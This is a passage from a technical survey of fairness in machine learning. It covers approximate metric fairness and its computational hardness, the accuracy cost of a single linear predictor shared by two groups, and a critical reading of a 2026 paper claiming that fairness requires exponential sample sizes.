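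Rothblum and Yona relax the condition in two ways. A predictor is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if, for two people drawn at random from the population,

P( |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ) ≤ α.

Here γ is a small additional difference in treatment, and α is the share of pairs that may exceed even that. This α is unrelated to the corruption rate, and the data in this problem are clean.

The relaxed condition no longer protects any particular person. But if α = 0.01, the predictor can treat at most 10% of people unfairly relative to more than 10% of the population, because otherwise more than 1% of pairs would violate the condition. This protects every large group, including groups that nobody thought of in advance. Small groups may still be unprotected. A group that makes up 0.5% of the population appears in just under 1% of pairs, so the predictor could treat all its members unfairly relative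 to everyone and still meet the condition.

### Why only the approximate version generalises

For a fixed list of people and a known metric, Dwork and colleagues find the best perfectly fair predictions with a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. A learner also has to be fair to people it hasn't seen. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss a violation that affects one applicant in a million, so the learner can't confirm from the sample that there are no violations, just as it can't confirm exact parity between groups.

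The share of pairs in violation is easier to estimate, because it is an average of outcomes that are each 0 or 1. Pairs that share a person aren't independent, so Rothblum and Yona divide the sample into pairs that don't overlap. For 1,000 predictors, about 2,120 pairs, or 4,240 people, are then enough by Hoeffding's inequality to estimate every predictor's share of violations to within 0.05 with probability 0.95. The minority share affects the sample size only indirectly, because protecting a smaller group requires a smaller α, which takes more data to verify.

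Infinite classes need an additional step, because a tiny change in a predictor can turn a pair from fair to unfair. Rothblum and Yona replace this jump with a steep ramp, at the price of slightly more slack in γ. They measure the richness of the class by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well its members can match random labels on average. For classes where this shrinks like 1/√m with the sample size m, they prove that a sample of order

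ln(1/δ) / (ε_α²·ε_γ²)

is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class that is (α, γ)-fair on the sample is then (α + ε_α, γ + ε_γ)-fair on the population.

### An easy task that perfect fairness makes infeasible

A learner can guarantee perfect fairness by examining every possible pair of people instead of a sample. Rothblum and Yona show that this can take too long even when the learning task is trivial. In a simplified version of their construction, each applicant has n yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally common, and an applicant repays exactly when the first feature is "yes". Without a fairness requirement, the learner can copy the first feature and make no mistakes.

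The metric is one of two kinds:

- Under an unrestrictive metric, all applicants are at distance 1 from each other, so every predictor is perfectly fair.
- Under a restrictive metric, each applicant has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 who has the opposite label. A perfectly fair predictor must give both the same probability, so its errors on the two add up to 1 and its risk is exactly 1/2.

The learner receives a full description of the metric and can calculate any distance, but it can't tell which kind of metric it has. The metric uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. The description contains a string y of 2n bits, and two applicants with opposite labels are at distance 0 if the generator, applied to the pattern of their differences in the other n − 1 features,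 outputs y. Under the restrictive metric, y is an output of the generator, while under the unrestrictive one, y is truly random and almost certainly no pattern produces it.

An efficient learner must therefore behave almost identically in both cases. If it often returns an accurate predictor under the unrestrictive metric, it also does so under the restrictive one, where every accurate predictor is unfair. To be reliably fair, it must return a predictor with risk close to 1/2 in both cases, even though copying the first feature is perfectly accurate and perfectly fair under the unrestrictive metric. This holds even if the learner can return predictors outside the hypothesis class.

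The result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. This is a minimal assumption in cryptography, and pseudorandom generators can be built from any such function. The result would fail if P = NP.

Here the learner has enough information to identify the best point on the front, unlike in the two-classifier problem, where the corrupted sample didn't contain the information the learner needed. With unlimited time, it could try all 2^(n−1) patterns, check whether any produces y, and return the right predictor. For n = 100, that would take about 20,000 years at a billion billion patterns per second, and no efficient algorithm can reliably reach the best point.

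Approximate fairness makes learning feasible here because it tolerates exactly the violations that are hard to find. Under the restrictive metric, two random applicants are counterparts with probability of only about 2^(−n), so copying the first feature meets the approximate condition for practically any α. Yet it gives every applicant the opposite decision from their counterpart, who is identical to them under the metric. Rothblum and Yona concede that these metrics are contrived and leave open whether natural ones cause the same problem, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

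### Learning under a fairness constraint

Rothblum and Yona call their goal probably approximately correct and fair (PACF) learning. For every metric, every population and every choice of α and γ, a large enough sample must give the learner a predictor h that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

1. is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair on the population, and
2. has a risk at most ε above that of the best predictor in the class that is (α − ε_α, γ − ε_γ)-fair.

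In the strong version of the definition, the tolerances ε, ε_α and ε_γ can be as small as the user likes, so the learner approaches the front at the chosen fairness level as it gets more data.

In the relaxed version, a function g turns the required level (α, γ) into a stricter level (α′, γ′), and the learner only has to match predictors that meet the stricter level. Its output must still be (α, γ)-fair. The gap between the two levels doesn't shrink with more data.

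With unlimited computing time, a learner can achieve the strong version for every class whose Rademacher complexity shrinks as described. It does so by minimising the empirical risk among predictors that are slightly fairer on the sample than required. Rothblum and Yona's introduction gives a sample size of order 1/ε² when all tolerances equal ε, but their detailed theorem gives 1/ε⁴, and later work also cites their generalisation bound as 1/ε⁴. For tolerances of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's bound is about a billion examples.

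### Linear and logistic predictors

Efficient algorithms are harder to find because the set of approximately fair predictors isn't convex. Two approximately fair predictors can each badly violate fairness on a different pair of individuals. Their average may violate it on both pairs and so no longer be approximately fair. Standard optimisation methods rely on the set being convex.

Rothblum and Yona therefore limit the average size of the violations instead of their number. The size of a violation is the amount by which |h(x) − h(x′)| exceeds d(x, x′), or zero if it doesn't. For linear predictors, this gives a convex problem.

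If the average is at most αγ, no more than a share α of pairs can exceed their distance by more than γ, so the output is as fair as required. Conversely, a predictor that exceeds the distance by more than γ* on at most a share αγ − γ* of pairs has an average violation of at most αγ, so the learner competes with it. This gives

g(α, γ) = (αγ − γ*, γ*)

for any γ* that leaves both numbers positive. At α = γ = 0.1, the learner might have to match only predictors that are (0.005, 0.005)-fair, a level 20 times stricter in both respects.

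The loss of accuracy can be noticeable. Suppose half of all applicants have profile A and repay, the other half have profile B and default, and the metric puts the profiles 0.5 apart. Half of all random pairs are mixed, so α = 0.1 doesn't permit violations on them. With γ = 0.1, the approval probabilities may differ by 0.6, and the lowest possible risk is 0.20. The efficient learner keeps the average violation at 0.01, which allows 0.02 on each mixed pair. Its probabilities can therefore differ by only 0.52, and its risk is 0.24 however much data it has. A perfectly fair predictor has a risk of at least 0.25. Rothblum and Yona don't prove that every efficient algorithm must have a gap between its risk and the lowest possible risk.

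Their positive theorems cover two classes:

| Class | Approval probability | Sample size and running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | (1 + ⟨w, x⟩)/2 | polynomial in 1/ε, 1/ε_α, 1/ε_γ and log(1/δ) |
| Logistic | 1/(1 + exp(−4ℓ⟨w, x⟩)), with ℓ at most L | the same for fixed L, but exponential in L |

The vectors w and x have length at most 1, and ⟨w, x⟩ is their inner product. Neither bound depends on the number of features. For linear predictors, the part of the sample bound that comes from fairness is of order

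ln(1/δ) / (ε_α·min{ε_α, ε_γ/2})².

The constants and the strict benchmark make the required sample size enormous. At α = γ = 0.1, the (0.005, 0.005) benchmark is meaningful only if the tolerances ε_α and ε_γ are below 0.005. With both at 0.0025 and δ = 0.05, the full formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ examples.

Logistic predictors can change more sharply from refusal to approval, which suits an employer who wants to hire everyone above some quality score. Their fairness constraints aren't convex, even when they measure the size of violations instead of the number. Rothblum and Yona avoid this problem with an improper learner, which maps the features into an infinite-dimensional space where linear functions can approximate logistic ones. The sample bound grows faster than exp(9L·ln(4L/ε)), where ε is the smallest tolerance. For L = 3 and ε = 0.05, it exceeds 10⁶⁶ examples. The theorem shows that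 efficient learning is possible in principle when the transition is gradual, but the bound is too large to give a bank a usable guarantee.

### Hardness with ordinary data

Group fairness can also be computationally hard, even without contrived metrics. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) studies an auditor who wants to find the subgroup that a decision rule treats most unequally. Each applicant has k features that follow a standard normal distribution, and each subgroup consists of the applicants on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. The paper's measure of unfairness is then a quarter of the disparity between the subgroup and everyone else.

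Every such subgroup contains exactly half of the population, so the difficulty doesn't come from small groups. The VC dimension is k, and a sample of order k/ε² is enough to estimate the disparity of all subgroups at once to within ε. But Huang and Juba prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a subgroup whose unfairness is within 1/(log k)^(1/2 + c) of the largest, for any c > 0. Such an algorithm also can't guarantee a subgroup with even a 1/poly(k) fraction of the largest unfairness. The proof assumes that the Learning With Errors problem, which is to tell whether a set of numbers comes from noisy linear equations or is random, takes nearly exponential time. This assumption is stronger than the existence of one-way functions, but cryptographers widely believe it.

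Auditing matters for learning because several earlier papers, cited by Huang and Juba, found that learning a fair classifier is computationally equivalent to auditing for the same subgroups. Huang and Juba also prove a similar limit for accuracy alone, when the learner seeks the best hyperplane through the origin and the labels are arbitrary. For this class, the learner therefore cannot efficiently reach the most accurate point on the front, whatever the fairness notion. Rothblum and Yona's linear predictors avoid this obstacle because their approval probabilities change gradually, which makes minimising the empirical risk a convex problem.

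Woodworth and colleagues also responded to computational hardness by relaxing the fairness requirement. Equalized odds requires the prediction to be independent of the group, given the true label. They replace full independence with a condition on second moments, such as correlations, so that an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal linear predictor for a convex loss.

### When nobody knows the metric

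Rothblum and Yona assume that the learner knows the whole metric. In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) assume only that experts can judge the distance for a random sample of pairs of individuals. Their notion, metric multifairness, uses a fixed collection of sets of pairs. In each set, the average difference in treatment may exceed the average distance by at most τ. If each set contains at least a share q of all pairs, the number of judgments needed grows like the logarithm of the number of sets, divided by qτ². They prove that no learner can make useful predictions without this logarithmic dependence on the number of sets.

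This protects only the sets in the collection, whereas approximate metric-fairness protects every group that is large enough. A rich collection can still protect many individuals. If the pairs in one set are 0.01 apart on average and τ = 0.01, then for at least 80% of those pairs, the difference between the two predictions exceeds the distance by at most 0.1. But the learner has to search the collection for violated conditions. Kim and colleagues show how to do this efficiently if the collection is easy to learn, and prove that in general no efficient algorithm exists if one-way functions exist.

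An auditor may find it easier to point out an unfair decision than to state a distance between two people. In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020), the learner decides on a small batch of people in each round, and an auditor then names one unfairly treated pair, if there is one. When the people are random draws from a population, the average of the learner's policies over T rounds is nearly as accurate as the best fair policy. The share of pairs whose difference in treatment exceeds the auditor's tolerance by more than T^(−1/4) (0.1 after 10,000 rounds) is also of order T^(−1/4).

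A 2022 revision corrected an error in the proof and added the assumption that, in the rounds without a violation, some policy that is fair in every round does at least as well as the learner. Bechavod and colleagues argue that this is plausible when the rounds resemble each other. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) greatly reduces the computation that such learners need, if they can call a routine for ordinary learning problems.

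Other papers try to recover the metric itself. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) approximates it by asking a limited number of questions of a human arbiter, who must know the field and be free of explicit bias. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that provably learns the metric behind a set of query responses. A learner that uses a recovered metric is only as fair as the judgments the metric was learned from, and any error in the metric adds to the slack γ.

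## One linear predictor for two groups

The learners discussed so far predict a yes-or-no label. A lender may also want to predict a number, such as how much it will lose on a loan. A formula that predicts this well for one group may work badly for another. Fallah and colleagues study how close a single linear formula for both groups can get to the Pareto front when the lender has to estimate the formula from clean data. The results below come from the October 2026 revision of their paper, which first appeared in August 2025.

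### Two groups with different coefficients

Fallah and colleagues call the groups red and blue. Each person has d features x, and the outcome in group g is

y = x·β_g + noise,

where β_g is the group's own list of d coefficients and the noise has mean zero and variance σ_g². The lender must use one list β for everyone. A group's error is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, which works out as

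R_g(β) = (β − β_g)ᵀ Σ_g (β − β_g) + σ_g².

Σ_g is the average of xxᵀ in the group, which equals the covariance matrix if the features have mean zero. The first term is the error added by using coefficients other than the group's own, and no predictor can remove the second. Disparity is the gap |R_r(β) − R_b(β)|.

Domination now involves three numbers: the red group's error, the blue group's error and the disparity.

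### The frontier in the population

This three-way comparison comes from *Algorithm Design* by Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), which describes the frontier for a designer who knows the whole population. The frontier's shape depends on what they call group skew, which compares the groups' errors under two predictors, the best one for the red group and the best one for the blue group. If each group has a lower error than the other under its own best predictor, the inputs are group-balanced, and the frontier runs from one of these predictors to the other. Moving along it always helps one group and harms the other. If one group has the lower error under both predictors, the inputs are skewed towards that group, and the frontier also includes predictors that are worse for both groups but have a smaller gap between the groups' errors.

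An example in the working paper by Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) has a single yes-or-no feature that matches the label for 3/4 of the red group and 2/3 of the blue group. Copying the feature is best for both groups, with errors of 1/4 and 1/3. The only way to narrow the gap is to ignore the feature some of the time, and the gap closes only when the predictor is no better than a coin toss for either group. Every mixture of copying and coin-tossing is on the frontier, even though it levels down, making both groups worse off to make them more equal. Some people would still choose to level down. In one experiment on dividing money that the paper cites, 31% of subjects preferred a more equal division in which everybody got less.

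Liang and colleagues also consider a regulator who controls the inputs while a lender picks the most accurate algorithm. If the permitted inputs are group-balanced, banning group membership as an input leaves the regulator worse off, however she weighs fairness against accuracy, because she could do better by selectively adding noise to the inputs.

Fallah and colleagues give a condition for group balance in the linear model. The red group's noise variance may exceed the blue group's by at most (β_r − β_b)ᵀ Σ_b (β_r − β_b), which is the increase in the blue group's mean squared error when the lender uses the red coefficients. The same must hold with the groups swapped. The model is therefore balanced whenever the noise variances are equal.

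### The best predictor for a given λ

In a balanced model, the lender can choose a point on the frontier by minimising

λR_r(β) + (1 − λ)R_b(β), with λ between 0 and 1.

This λ divides concern between the two groups, whereas the λ of earlier sections put a price on disparity. Setting the derivative to zero gives

λΣ_r(β − β_r) + (1 − λ)Σ_b(β − β_b) = 0,

and solving for β gives the frontier predictor

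β_λ = Σ_λ⁻¹ [λΣ_r β_r + (1 − λ)Σ_b β_b], where Σ_λ = λΣ_r + (1 − λ)Σ_b.

With one feature, β_λ is a weighted average of the two groups' coefficients. Suppose the feature has mean zero in both groups, with variance 1 in the red group and 4 in the blue group. The red coefficient is 3, the blue one is 2, and both noise variances are 1. The weight on the red coefficient is then w = λ/(4 − 3λ).

| λ | β_λ | Red error | Blue error | Disparity |
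|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 1.64 | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| 2/3 | 2.33 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

When the two groups are weighted equally, the best coefficient is closer to 2 than to 3, because the feature varies more in the blue group and the same error in the coefficient adds four times as much to that group's loss. As λ increases, disparity falls until λ reaches 2/3 and then rises, so a larger λ does not consistently mean more or less fairness.

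Predicting 0 for everyone gives an error of 10 in the red group and 17 in the blue group, a disparity of 7, and every row of the table dominates this predictor. Any other constant c adds c² to both errors, so the disparity stays at 7. Constant predictors satisfy demographic parity and equal opportunity, but their gap in squared error depends on the outcomes.

In a finite class, some points on the front minimised no weighted sum. Fallah and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in a balanced linear model with at least two features. The frontier is strictly convex if the groups' coefficients differ, and each point on it belongs to some λ. (With one feature the weights reach every point too, as w takes every value from 0 to 1.)

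Without balance, the weights miss part of the frontier. Suppose the blue group's noise variance were 3 instead of 1. At the blue group's best coefficient, 2, its error would be 3, still higher than the red group's error of 2. Lowering the coefficient to 1.67 would raise the blue error to 3.44 and the red error to 2.78, but narrow the gap from 1 to 0.67. Coefficients from 1.67 up to 2 are all undominated, but no λ selects any below 2. In such a population, the estimation results below hold only for the part of the frontier that the weights reach.

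### Estimating the predictor when the covariances are known

A lender may have the features of all its applicants but repayment results for only a few of them. It then knows Σ_r and Σ_b almost exactly and has to learn only the coefficients, from n_r red and n_b blue borrowers. The best method is to fit ordinary least squares to each group separately and put the two estimates, b_r and b_b, into the formula for the frontier predictor:

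Σ_λ⁻¹ [λΣ_r b_r + (1 − λ)Σ_b b_b].

Fallah and colleagues prove that this estimator is minimax, meaning that no other has a lower expected loss in the worst case. An estimator's loss is how much its weighted error exceeds that of β_λ. The result is exact, with no unknown constants. For the lower bound, they suppose that the true coefficients are drawn from a normal distribution. They can then calculate which estimator has the lowest average loss, and that loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss of every estimator. As the normal distribution gets wider, this bound rises to the loss of the estimator above.

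If the feature in the example is normally distributed and λ = 0.5, the expected loss is about 0.1/n_r + 0.4/n_b. With 100 borrowers from each group, this loss is 0.005, while the true frontier predictor has a weighted error of 1.40.

The loss doesn't depend on how far apart the two groups' coefficients are, because with known covariances the lender knows exactly how to weigh them in the compromise. The only errors come from the two least-squares fits.

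How the lender uses its knowledge also matters. It could instead estimate Σ_g b_g by averaging xy over each group's sample. This estimate is also right on average, but its error grows with the size of the true coefficients, so its worst-case loss is infinite when there are at least two features.

### The extra error when the covariances are unknown

A lender that has only the sample can minimise the weighted error on it, λR̂_r(β) + (1 − λ)R̂_b(β). The expected loss now has a variance term, which comes from noise in the outcomes and is of the same order as before. It also has what Fallah and colleagues call the bias term, which comes from not knowing the covariances. Even a lender that knew the coefficients were 3 and 2 would need the feature's variance in each group to find the right compromise.

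In the example, for large samples, the bias term is about

0.128 · (1/n_r + 1/n_b) · (β_r − β_b)².

With 100 borrowers from each group, it adds 0.0026 to the variance term of 0.005. If the coefficients were 3 apart instead of 1, it would add 0.023 and make up most of the loss. For features on a similar scale in both groups, the general bound is of order

λ²(1 − λ)² · d · (1/n_r + 1/n_b) · ‖β_r − β_b‖².

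It vanishes when the groups have the same coefficients, since any compromise between two equal formulas is the same formula. It also vanishes at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where the lender fits only one group. Mourtada had already shown that, for a single group, ordinary least squares is minimax whether or not the feature distribution is known. Knowing the covariances therefore helps only when one formula has to serve two groups.

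No estimator can avoid either term. Fallah and colleagues prove one lower bound for a lender who knows the covariances but not the coefficients, and another for a lender who knows the coefficients but not the covariances. Both bounds also apply to a lender who knows neither. They prove the second by constructing many populations whose covariances differ slightly in directions close to β_r − β_b, where a mistake about the covariances moves the compromise most. Both bounds match the corresponding upper bounds up to constant factors, so minimising the weighted sample error has the best possible dependence on the sample sizes, the number of features and the distance between the groups.

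The proofs assume that the features have light tails and don't cluster too closely around any hyperplane, and that each group has at least six times as many examples as features. The lower bounds use normally distributed features and coefficients of limited size. As with corrupted data, the theorems are much better evidence about rates than about how many borrowers a lender needs, because the constants can be large. One constant in the upper bounds is at least 66,000 in its general form, although a constant of about 19 can replace it for normally distributed features.

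### One group can bear most of the error

Each group's error can change much more than the weighted error does. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the lender's estimate is 2.25 instead of 2.20. The weighted error rises by only 0.006, but the red group's error falls by 0.078, because the estimate has moved towards that group's coefficient, and the blue group's rises by 0.090. At the frontier predictor, a small move helps one group about as much as it harms the other, so these effects cancel in the weighted sum. Only a much smaller term remains, which depends on the square of the estimation error.

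Which group gains is a matter of chance. Fallah and colleagues prove that, for known covariances of a simple form and with enough data, each group's error is lower than intended with probability close to one half. The two groups can never both gain, because β_λ already has the lowest weighted error.

The effects are uneven on average too. This is the expected change in each group's error in the example, with 100 borrowers from each group:

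| Covariances | Red error | Blue error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | +0.002 | +0.008 | +0.005 |
| Estimated | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.008 |

In the first row, the blue group loses four times as much because the same coefficient error affects it four times as much. This ratio does not depend on the sample sizes. If the two covariance matrices were equal, the groups would lose equally on average, even if nearly all the data came from one group.

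In the second row, the estimate is also slightly too high on average. That shifts error from the red group to the blue group and happens to cancel the red group's loss almost entirely. Such a shift can go in either direction and always cancels in the weighted sum, so a change of x in the red group's error comes with a change of −xλ/(1 − λ) in the blue group's. When λ is close to 1, a small gain for the red group means a much larger loss for the blue group, which has little weight in the objective.

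### How many examples to collect from each group

With known covariances and a fixed total number of examples, Fallah and colleagues' bound is lowest when

n_r/n_b = [λσ_r / ((1 − λ)σ_b)] · √[Tr(Σ_r Σ_λ⁻¹) / Tr(Σ_b Σ_λ⁻¹)],

where Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A group should supply more examples if it counts for more in the objective, if its outcomes are noisier or if its features vary more. The rule resembles one that the statistician Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1934 for dividing a survey between parts of a population. In the example at λ = 0.5, the lender should sample two blue borrowers for every red one, although it cares about both groups equally.

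The bias term changes this advice. If the features have similarly light tails in both groups, the bound on this term is lowest when the samples are equally large, whatever the value of λ. The more the groups' coefficients differ, the more this term matters. For the lender in the example, with 300 borrowers in total and unknown covariances, the large-sample formulas give:

| Distance between the coefficients | Best share of blue borrowers | Expected loss |
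|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.005 |
| 3 | 53% | 0.019 |

The lender doesn't know this distance in advance, so it may need a pilot sample before it can decide. Unlabelled applications, which are cheap to collect, would help more. If the lender could learn the covariances from them, the loss in every row would drop to 0.003.

These allocations minimise the total loss but don't divide it equally between the groups. When the covariances are known, the blue group's expected loss is four times the red group's, however the sample is divided. An example from either group improves the formula both groups share.

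### All values of λ at once

A policymaker may want to look at the whole estimated frontier before choosing λ. For this purpose, Fallah and colleagues bound the distance between the pair of group errors that the fitted predictor really has and the pair that β_λ would have. With high probability, the distance is at most

C · [√(k/n_r) + k/n_r + √(k/n_b) + k/n_b], where k = d + ln(8/δ),

for all λ between 0 and 1 simultaneously. The constant C depends on the population but not on the sample sizes or the number of features. The probability of failure is at most δ plus an amount that shrinks exponentially with the sample sizes. Noise in the outcomes must also have light tails.

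For large samples, the distance therefore shrinks like 1/√n_r + 1/√n_b. With 15 features and δ = 0.05, k is about 20. If the lender has 2,000 red and 200 blue borrowers, √(k/n_r) is 0.10 and √(k/n_b) is 0.32, so quadrupling the blue sample improves the bound far more than quadrupling the red one. The policymaker needs data on both groups even if she expects to favour one, because the predictor at each end of the frontier depends on only one group's data.

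This rate is slower than the 1/n_r + 1/n_b rate for the expected weighted loss because the bound covers each group's error separately, where gains and losses don't cancel as they do in the weighted sum. Even so, in a balanced population, a learner with enough clean data can approach every point of the frontier. The bound doesn't give the values of the two errors, so the policymaker would still have to estimate them to find, for example, the λ that makes them equal.

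In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024), Liu and Molinari estimate the position of the same frontier and the distance from a given algorithm to the fairest point on it, and they test hypotheses about both. Their results hold as the sample size goes to infinity, while Fallah and colleagues' bounds apply to finite samples.

### Experiments on synthetic data

Fallah and colleagues tested their predictions on artificial data with 15 normally distributed features and a noise variance of 1. They fitted predictors for 50 values of λ and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

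In the first setting, each group had 30 examples, but the standard deviation of the features was 1 in the red group and 2.5 in the blue group. At λ = 0.5, estimation raised the blue group's error more than the red group's. In the second setting, the red group had 50 examples and the blue group 30, with a standard deviation of 1.75 in both. Estimation then raised both groups' errors by roughly the same amount. As the theory predicts, unequal features caused uneven losses, but unequal sample sizes did not.

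They also found the point on the true frontier closest to each fitted predictor's average errors and recorded its λ. This effective λ was higher than the chosen λ when the chosen λ was small, and lower when it was large. A policymaker who strongly favours one group would therefore get a more moderate compromise than she asked for. The distortion was slightly larger when the covariances had to be estimated.

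In the allocation experiment with known covariances, the loss was lowest when 71% of the examples came from the red group, close to the predicted 73%. With unknown covariances, the best share moved towards 50% as the groups' coefficients grew further apart.

The data fit the linear model exactly, so these experiments test the mathematics but give little evidence of how large the effects are for real borrowers. With 15 features, most of the theorems require at least 90 examples per group, so they don't cover the samples of 30 and 50. The predicted patterns still appear in those samples, which suggests that the requirement is stricter than necessary.

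Linearity may not be essential. For logistic regression and related models, Fallah and colleagues find the same variance term, a bias term bounded by the squared distance between the groups' coefficients, and a shift of error from one group to the other that cancels in the weighted sum. This analysis is less precise, since it holds for one λ at a time, omits terms that shrink faster than 1/n, and has no matching lower bounds.

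## Learning with no limit on the labelling rule

Linear formulas and finite classes both severely restrict how outcomes can depend on features. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) drops these restrictions and argues that disparity remains even when the data are clean and a perfect classifier exists. Two of its three theorems describe where the Pareto front lies. The third concerns learners, and it shows less about fairness than the paper claims.

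### A trade-off from irreducible error

Than measures unfairness by a ratio of error rates. Let E₀ be the error rate in group 0 and E₁ the error rate among everyone else. The ratio is

ρ = E₁/E₀,

so ρ = 1 means equality, and a lower value means that group 0 suffers more errors. Group 0 can be of any size here, and the features reveal who belongs to it.

Suppose that no classifier, however complex, can bring group 0's error rate below some E₀* > 0. Since the risk is a weighted average of the two error rates,

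R(h) = P0·E₀ + P1·E₁ = E₀·(P0 + P1·ρ) ≥ E₀*·(P0 + P1·ρ).

The bracket is at least ρ when ρ ≤ 1 and at least P1·ρ otherwise. The risk is therefore at least ρE₀* in the first case and P1·ρE₀* in the second, which is Than's theorem on irreducible error.

For example, suppose group 0 makes up 20% of applicants and has an irreducible error of 0.20, while group 1 has an irreducible error of 0.05.

| Ratio | Error in group 0 | Error in group 1 | Lowest possible risk | Than's bound |
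|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

To equalise the error rates, the lender has to quadruple the errors in group 1, which helps nobody in group 0.

Accuracy and fairness conflict only when one group is harder to predict than the other. If the irreducible error were 0.20 in both groups, the most accurate rule would already have a ratio of 1, so fairness would not reduce accuracy. Than's summary, that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair", omits this condition. Than's discussion mentions it, but the theorem doesn't require it.

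The theorem allows any non-negative cost in place of errors. Than's examples include approvals and false negatives, which are meant to cover demographic parity and equalized odds. However, refusing everyone brings the number of approvals to zero, and approving everyone does the same for false negatives. The irreducible cost is then zero, and the theorem doesn't apply. (Pinzón and colleagues needed a different argument for their conflict between equal opportunity and accuracy.)

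### Classes that cannot fit one group

Than's theorem on limited classes has the same proof, except that E₀* is now the lowest error rate that any hypothesis in the class achieves in group 0. Suppose the bank must choose a credit score cutoff, approving everyone above it and rejecting everyone else, but in group 0 only the people in the middle third of scores repay. Every cutoff then misclassifies at least a third of the group. If error rates must be equal across groups, the risk is at least 1/3, even with unlimited clean data. Allowing the bank to approve an interval of scores instead removes this obstacle.

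The theorem does not capture another conflict, in which each group has a perfect rule but the two rules differ. Suppose people in group 0 repay if their score is above 700, and people in group 1 if theirs is above 600. Each group has its own perfect cutoff, so E₀* is zero whichever group we call group 0, but no single cutoff is perfect for both. The red and blue groups of the previous section also had a perfect rule each, with different coefficients.

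### Learning an arbitrary rule

For the theorem on learners, Than assumes that some rule classifies everyone correctly but places no limit on what that rule may be. The ratio also gets a floor c, between 0 and 1, in its denominator:

E₁ / max{E₀, c}.

Without the floor, the ratio could be very large when both error rates are very small. Than proves that for every learner, every sample size n and every c, there is a population on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4.

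In the proof, everyone in group 0 has a negative label. The proof divides the rest of the population into at least 2n equally common cells and labels each cell by a coin toss. A sample of n examples leaves at least half of the cells unseen. In an unseen cell, the learner is wrong half of the time on average, so E₁ averages at least 1/4. The ratio's denominator is at most 1, so the ratio is at least E₁.

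This is essentially a no-free-lunch theorem, a result showing that no learner succeeds in every situation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, describe the textbook version, which has the same constant. If a sample covers at most half of the possible instances, every learner has an expected risk of at least 1/4 on some population that another learner would classify perfectly.

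They also explain why such theorems are consistent with learning guarantees. The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation is relative to the hypothesis class, so the method can satisfy it and still do badly where a different class would succeed.

Than's theorem doesn't contradict the guarantee for finite classes, because its construction needs a class that can label at least 2n cells in every possible way, where n is the number of examples. A class of 1,000 classifiers can do this for at most nine cells, since ten cells have 1,024 labellings, so the construction stops working at five examples. The hard population also changes with the sample size. If the number of cells stayed fixed, a learner that memorised labels would eventually have the label of every cell.

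### Does a ratio of 1/4 show inequality?

The proof bounds only the numerator of the ratio. It shows that the learner can't avoid errors in group 1, but it doesn't show that the learner makes fewer errors in group 0. A classifier that tosses a fair coin for every applicant has an error rate of 1/2 in both groups, whatever the population, so its ratio is exactly 1 for any c up to 1/2. This classifier also satisfies Than's bound, which contradicts Than's conclusion that a learner needs assumptions about the population to achieve a ratio close to 1.

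The floor also changes what the score means. A perfect classifier scores 0, because 0/c = 0, and so does a classifier that is wrong about everyone in group 0 and nobody else. There can therefore be equality between the groups when the expected score is at least 1/4, and extreme inequality when the score is 0.

Many sensible learners would still treat the groups unequally in this construction. Suppose group 0 is 20% of the population, and a learner sees 1,000 examples when there are 2,000 cells. If it memorises the labels and guesses in unseen cells, it soon makes no mistakes in group 0, but about 67% of the cells remain unseen and E₁ is about 0.34. With c = 0.05, the ratio is 6.7. The larger group does worse here because its labels follow no pattern, whereas Than attributes such disparities to small groups being hard to learn.

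Than also proves that the expected risk is at least c·P1 times the expected ratio, and describes this as a trade-off between cost and fairness. The expected ratio is therefore at most the expected risk divided by c·P1, so greater accuracy rules out a high ratio. For example, with c = 0.05 and P1 = 0.8, an expected risk of 0.01 limits the expected ratio to 0.25.

### The exponential sample size

Combining the two inequalities, Than concludes that the worst-case expected risk is at least P1·c/4, and lets the floor c shrink as the sample size n grows. A slowly shrinking floor represents strict fairness because it limits how large the ratio can become. With P1 = 0.8 and c = 1/ln n, a risk of 0.01 requires ln n ≥ 20, or about 485 million examples, and a risk of 0.001 requires about 7 × 10⁸⁶. With c = 1/n, the same bound allows a risk of 0.01 with 20 or more examples.

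But the worst-case risk doesn't depend on c, which only affects how Than scores the learner. The inequality holds for every c, including c = 1, so the worst-case risk is at least 0.2 at every sample size. No number of examples, even an exponential one, guarantees a risk of 0.01. Choosing a smaller c only weakens the bound. No step of the argument requires the learner to be fair, so the exponential figure isn't due to fairness.

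With a finite class, a learner can enforce a limit on the ratio using far less data. Suppose there are 1,000 classifiers, δ = 0.05 and c = 0.05, and the target is the most accurate classifier with a ratio of at most 1. By the earlier argument for caps, about 150,000 examples from each group are enough to guarantee a ratio of at most 1.5. If the floor c is ten times lower, the same argument gives 15 million. The number of examples needed grows like 1/c², which is fast but not exponential.

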